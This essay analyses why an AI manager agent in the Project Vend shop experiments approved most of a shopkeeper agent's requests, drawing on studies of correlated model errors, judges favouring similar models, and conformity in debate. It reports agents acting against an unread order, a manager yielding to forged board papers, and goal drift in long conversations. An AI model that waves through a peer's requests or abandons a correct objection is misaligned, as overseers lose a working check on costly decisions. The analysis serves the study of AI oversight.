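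The shop risked buying the same thing twice. Backlund does not say that it did, and because Claudius reported its order at once, the manager had the information it needed to cancel its own plan. Without that report, the manager might well have placed a second order.

Backlund's story is consistent with the finding in Andon Labs' 2025 safety report that no operations agent had tried to overrule or sidestep a decision by the CEO. Claudius did go against an order this time, but it had not read the order when it acted. In its reply, the manager treated the delay in reading messages as disobedience.

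The manager's complaint about a "third time" is harder to assess. Claudius may have ignored or missed two earlier orders, which would suggest the problem was common. But Seymour Cash had exaggerated before, and Backlund, who was retelling the exchange from memory, does not describe the other two occasions.

A late message matters more when agents can spend money themselves. In December 2025, Anthropic still made Claudius go to a human before each purchase in the office, so a person could have noticed that both agents wanted the same item. Backlund does not mention such a check in 2026. Andon Labs could prevent duplicate orders with a simple software rule that requires an agent to reserve an item before starting checkout and blocks the other agent from buying it until the reservation ends. This would work even if neither agent read the other's messages.

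### Luna and the forgotten lateness policy

Luna, another of Andon Labs' agents, shows that a manager can be lenient even without a shopkeeper agent to agree with. It manages Andon Market, a gift shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started with $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna hired people to work in the shop, though Andon Labs is their legal employer.

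One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and the lateness continued for months. Luna warned the worker and arranged extra training, but did nothing that affected the worker's contract. Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then consider whether the worker was still suitable.

Even then, Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. A member of Andon's staff told it that the worker had already received warnings, and it agreed to the dismissal after further prompting. Luna had given warnings itself, so it had apparently forgotten those as well as the policy. People at Andon Labs reviewed the dismissal recommendation and carried it out.

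Luna and Seymour Cash, the manager in Project Vend, were both lenient despite having a written rule and the power to enforce it, but the causes were different, at least on the surface. Seymour Cash stated its margin rule and then made exceptions when Claudius gave a reason. Luna no longer remembered its rule, so it could not apply it.

Luna's staff did not always follow its instructions, either. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna gave the same worker permission to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew it, but the worker bought them anyway. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article about another employee, who would ignore a request to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and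 praised its flexibility over time off.

Andon Market also shows that a newer model does not guarantee a profit. Luna's model was newer than any that ran the office shop in 2025, but by September 2026 the $100,000 had fallen to about $60,000, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. A shop with a lease and employees has much higher costs than a fridge in an office, and a reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers inside.

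After the dismissal, Luna moved quickly to fill the vacancy. Barmann writes that the candidate it recommended was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview.

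## Why the manager came to agree with the shopkeeper

Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has run an experiment to find out why Seymour Cash, the manager, approved so much of what Claudius proposed. Between them, they have offered three explanations: both agents ran on the same model, Anthropic had trained that model to be helpful, and the agents strayed from their instructions during long conversations. The published cases suggest two more. The manager often knew only what Claudius told it about a customer, and its rules restricted discounts but not refunds or credits.

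All five explanations could be true at once, but each needs a different fix. For example, switching the manager to another company's model would not fix a rule that leaves out refunds, and a better refund rule would not help a manager that can't recognise a bad contract.

### One model in both roles

Anthropic thinks the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. The manager was therefore likely to accept whatever Claudius had found reasonable, unless its different instructions drew its attention to a problem.

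Andon Labs describes an error that a second copy of the model might well miss. A customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked a vending machine agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped it. A second copy of the model would share any misjudgment the first made about what a snack business can plausibly do.

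Some invented numbers show how much a shared blind spot can cost. Suppose Claudius sends the manager 100 bad requests and the manager catches 70 per cent of them, so it misses 30. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 are of a kind the model never recognises as bad. The manager catches none of those 60 and 70 per cent of the other 40, which is 28, so it misses 72. In general:

**Missed requests = 100 × [b + (1 − b) × (1 − c)]**

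Here b is the share of bad requests in the blind spot, and c is the share of the rest that the manager catches. Raising c from 70 to 90 per cent reduces the misses from 72 to 64 in every 100 bad requests, while halving b and leaving c at 70 per cent reduces them to 51. A manager whose weaknesses differ from the shopkeeper's could therefore help more than a more capable one that shares them.

The blind spot could also explain a larger share of the requests that reached the manager than of Claudius's mistakes overall. Claudius would tend to drop a plan it could see was bad, so the plans it sent to the manager had already passed one check by the same model.

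The onion contract fits this explanation because neither agent saw a problem with it. The $500 gym forecast fits too. The forged board papers do not fit it, because both agents suspected fraud before they gave in. The manager's 100 or more refusals also show that the model could object in one role to what it had proposed in the other.

Andon Labs could test whether the shared model was a cause by giving the requests Seymour Cash received to managers running on other models, with the same prompt and tools. If those managers refused many requests that Seymour Cash had approved, while new copies of the same Claude model approved them again, the shared model would be an important cause. If every manager approved about as many, the result would be harder to interpret, because models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

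### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. In one data set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Two models picking among the wrong options at random would match a third of the time, but these models matched about 60 per cent of the time. In another data set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the models matched 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent expected from random choice.

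Models from the same developer matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A manager running on another company's model would therefore probably catch some of Claudius's errors but miss others for the same reasons Claudius made them. This overlap may grow as models improve.

The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often a manager would miss a shopkeeper's error. It also comes from pairs of different models. Claudius and Seymour Cash were the same model with different instructions, so their mistakes probably overlapped more than an average pair's. Exam questions also have correct answers, which a refund request may not. But the researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to a manager's work, and the models tended to differ from human ratings in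 the same direction.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested models in a job more like the manager's. Nine models acted as judges. They marked written answers by 39 models as right or wrong, using 8,707 exam questions, and had to rely on their own knowledge because they did not have the correct answers. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure how similar each judge was to each model it marked:

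**Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If that is 80 per cent and the two models agree 90 per cent of the time, their similarity is 0.5. Without this correction, any two accurate models would seem similar just because both are usually right.

All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves. This was partly because the similar models were often better, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

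This is good evidence for Anthropic's explanation, since the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and were therefore about as similar as two AIs can be. But none of the nine judges was a Claude model, and each graded an answer once, without getting a reply from the model that wrote it. So the study can help explain why the manager liked a bad proposal when it first saw it, but not why it would refuse a request and then change its mind.

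### A ruthless prompt on a helpful model

Anthropic also suspects that training Claude to be helpful was to blame. It says the agents made business decisions from something like "the perspective of a friend who just wants to be nice". Petersson gave Latent Space a similar hypothesis, that however hard a prompt pushes the agents, "deep down they are still helpful assistants".

The manager's prompt told it to put profit first, but a prompt is only text that the model reads and doesn't change the model itself, as training does. Many of the messages the manager then received were requests from Claudius, and a model with a strong habit of granting requests could be as obliging to Claudius as Claudius was to customers.

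This would explain why the manager approved so many requests and why it praised weak ideas such as the onion contract. It would also explain why Claudius complied with some requests that involved no business judgement. Anthropic says its staff persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji or sign-off.

But the manager was not always nice. It ended a free promotion in the newsroom, told Claudius to demand proof of the board meeting, and in 2026 threatened Claudius's job. Discounts also fell sharply after the manager arrived, which suggests that its prompt had some influence. Helpfulness explains a general tendency better than it explains any particular decision.

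It is unclear how far a harsher prompt could have counteracted the training. Anthropic reports that more aggressive prompting solved some of the manager's problems, but its example is the overnight rambling, not the approvals. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight versions of the prompt for a model that judged a debate between other models. They ranged from a "troublemaker" that valued independent reasoning to a "peacemaker" that valued harmony above accuracy. The choice of prompt made little difference to the results.

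The researchers take this as a sign that debates with a judge are robust. For a shop, the same finding would be discouraging, because it would mean that a harsher prompt makes the manager only slightly stricter. But the finding may not apply to a shop. When two debaters disagree, even a judge inclined to please everyone has to rule against one of them. The manager usually heard only from Claudius, so it could please everyone in the conversation by saying yes.

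Training can also change. Petersson said newer models behave less like assistants, and he linked this to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In Andon Labs' simulation, Opus 5 even refused refunds. So even if helpfulness training explains the manager's conduct in 2025, later Claude managers won't necessarily all be lenient.

Andon Labs could test whether the manager agrees out of helpfulness or because of a blind spot by showing its model the same refund in two ways, once as a request from Claudius for approval and once as a past transaction in an audit. If the model criticises the refund in the audit but approves it when Claudius asks, it can see the problem and is approving it to be helpful. If it accepts the refund both times, a blind spot is more likely.

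### What long conversations may have done

Petersson also hypothesized that when the two agents write to each other for hours, "the context fills up with them rather than the external things". A language model produces each message by continuing the text in its context window. At the start of a conversation, the manager's window might hold its instructions, some sales figures and a few orders. After a night of chat, most of the text would be the agents' own messages, and the next message would tend to resemble them.

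Anthropic and Andon Labs gave The Wall Street Journal a related explanation for Claudius's behaviour in the newsroom. They thought a full context window might have made it lose track of its goals.

The Latent Space interview suggests that the content of the window may matter as well as its length. In the first version of Vending-Bench, the simulated shop, the window slid forward as an agent worked, so the amount of text stayed constant. An agent still broke down over its $2 daily fee. One of the hosts pointed out that this agent kept trying to close its business and kept seeing the same charge, perhaps 30 times. Backlund emphasized length more. He said the main lesson from that version was that very full windows made models fail, when AI companies were not yet training them for long contexts.

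The overnight messages fit this explanation best. The newsroom case may fit too, since the manager accepted the forged papers after talking with Claudius. But the agents needed only a short exchange to inflate the gym proposal, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the onion contract followed hours of chat.

Andon Labs' safety report also mentions a daily scheduled message prompting an agent to reflect on its goals and actions. If the manager received these messages, one a day was not enough to keep it focused on business overnight.

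A simple test would be to give each decision to a fresh copy of the manager, with its original instructions and the facts of the request but none of the earlier chat. If the fresh copies refused far more often, the conversation was affecting the manager's judgement. An experiment in *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) suggests how to tell whether the amount of text or its content was responsible.

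Researchers gave difficult maths and science questions to teams of ten copies of a small model. In one version, the agents read each other's reasoning before answering again. In another, they reconsidered alone. In a third, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, which filled up the context but gave them no answer to agree with. Andon Labs could run a test like the third by giving the manager a lot of unrelated shop correspondence before a decision. If this made the manager as lenient as a chat with Claudius did, the amount of text would be the likely cause.

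In the teams that read each other's reasoning, agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time. They conformed at high rates even when each read the reasoning of only two others. Debate used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens as reconsidering alone, and was no more accurate. These models were far smaller than Claude Sonnet, so the percentages are weak evidence about the shop, but the study shows that agents can conform without a long conversation.

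### How repeated requests turn into approvals

A long exchange could also lead to more approvals without any change in the manager's judgement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the manager refuses any single plea 60 per cent of the time. Claudius repeats the plea after each refusal, up to three times in all, and stops as soon as the manager approves. The chance that the manager refuses all three times is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so:

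**Chance of approval = 1 − 0.6³ = about 78 per cent**

The manager will probably refuse any single plea, but it approves most requests because the shopkeeper keeps asking. By the fourth plea, the chance that it has approved a request rises to 87 per cent. Seymour Cash's real record was close to this, at about eight approvals for every refusal, or 89 per cent.

The 60 per cent is made up, so the match doesn't show that the manager worked this way. The calculation also treats every plea as a new decision. A manager that remembered its first refusal and stuck to it would approve fewer requests, and one that Claudius gradually wore down would approve more. But Backlund did describe the manager as starting out tough and then agreeing to an exception as the two kept talking.

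The problem in this example is that Claudius can resubmit a request after a refusal, while an approval is final. Andon Labs could test for this problem by letting Claudius submit each request only once. If approvals fell sharply, many of them had depended on Claudius asking again. The fix would be simple, because it needs neither a new model nor a better prompt.

### Giving up a correct answer

In the newsroom, the manager began with the right answer and then abandoned it. Several research groups have studied this behaviour by having agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and then answer again.

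*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) includes tests of Sonnet 4.5, the model both agents ran on when the journalists forged the board papers. Three copies of it debated 120 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. A majority had the correct answer at the start of 93 debates, and the group lost it in only two of those (2.15 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 7.5 per cent.

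The model was much more likely to change its answer when the researchers challenged it directly. After it answered a question, they argued for a different answer, using anything from a vague suggestion to a confident claim that its reasoning was wrong. Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct answer in 38.7 per cent of these challenges, and in 43.2 per cent when the researchers added that other experts agreed with the challenge. The researchers seem to have chosen questions on which each model often changed its mind, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably lower.

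The instructions may explain part of this difference. In the debates, the researchers told the agents to defend their answers unless they found a real error in their own reasoning. An agent in a correct majority also had at least one other copy that agreed with it. The manager had no such support if Claudius changed its mind first, so its position was more like that of a model in the direct challenge. But an exam question has a correct answer that the model may know, while the manager had to decide whether a board existed and whom to believe.

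The later Sonnet 4.6 gave up a correct answer in only 11.3 per cent of the direct challenges. This fits Backlund's impression that the agents worked together better when they ran on newer models in 2026.

Yao and colleagues studied pairs of agents running the same model, which is closer to the shop's arrangement of one manager and one shopkeeper. When the two agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, they failed to settle on the right answer in 62 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. With three copies of the model, the failure rate fell to between 32 and 49 per cent.

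The figures for pairs overstate how often an agent gave up a correct answer, because they include cases in which the agents kept disagreeing. Continued disagreement could even have been a good result in the newsroom, where the manager only had to keep charging for snacks until somebody produced proof. The experiments also used Qwen and Llama rather than Claude. Still, the results suggest that two copies of a model are poor at settling a disagreement, and that adding a third could help.

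Discussion also corrects mistakes, and the agents would lose those corrections if they were stopped from discussing decisions. Li and colleagues calculated what would have happened in 6,525 debates among smaller models if each group had kept its first answer. This would have prevented 251 changes from right to wrong, but also 804 changes from wrong to right. Nobody has made the same count for Seymour Cash and Claudius, so it is unknown how often their conversations improved a decision. The published cases can't be used to estimate this, because Anthropic and Andon Labs selected them partly for being striking.

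### What the manager knew about a customer

The manager may have approved many requests because Claudius made them sound reasonable. This explanation is an inference from Backlund's account of how the exceptions came about, and neither company has proposed it.

If a customer had deceived Claudius, the manager would see only Claudius's summary. Even a strict manager running on a different model, with a fresh context window, might then approve the request.

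This explanation fits the exceptions for customers and perhaps the gym forecast, since the $500 came from Claudius. The onion contract suggests that it isn't the full explanation. The manager itself wrote to the engineer, had the prices and drew up the terms, so Claudius's summary can't have hidden the risk. The explanation also fits the forged board papers poorly, because Claudius passed them on with an accurate warning.

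The experiments on debate don't test whether missing information contributed to the manager's agreement, since every agent in them could read the full question. Andon Labs could test this by attaching the customer's original messages to a random half of Claudius's requests. If the manager refused more of those requests than the others, missing information was part of the problem.

Another test would be to give experienced human shop managers the same summaries that Seymour Cash received. If they also approved about eight requests for every one they refused, Seymour Cash was no more lenient than a person would have been with the same information. If they refused most requests, or asked Claudius for evidence, the summaries would do less to excuse Seymour Cash's leniency.

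### The favours that the rules left open

The manager may also have followed its rules too literally, though this is another inference, based on the "Build the empire" message and Anthropic's totals. Its 50 per cent margin rule could block a discount but not a refund or store credit. If the manager watched prices more closely than the money going back to customers, Claudius could stay generous by giving refunds and store credit instead of discounts.

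This explanation doesn't require the manager to have a blind spot, a wish to please or a confused memory. It also predicts the change in Anthropic's reported figures better than the other explanations do. A manager that was simply too helpful should have let discounts through as readily as refunds, but discounts fell while refunds and credits rose. The number of free items also fell, as this explanation would predict, since a free item has no margin.

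Backlund's example counts against this explanation, because in it the manager grants a discount, which its rule restricted. The explanation also does little to account for the onion contract or the overnight messages. Some of the extra refunds may have been for prepaid orders that fell through, which were unrelated to the manager's rules.

Anthropic could check this explanation against the shop's existing records. If refunds and credits replaced discounts, customers who were refused a discount should have later received more refunds and credits than similar customers who never asked for a discount. A new experiment could set a weekly limit on the combined value of discounts, refunds and credits. If the manager kept to the limit, its earlier rules were probably too narrow, but if it made exceptions whenever Claudius described a deserving customer, a better rule would not have been enough.
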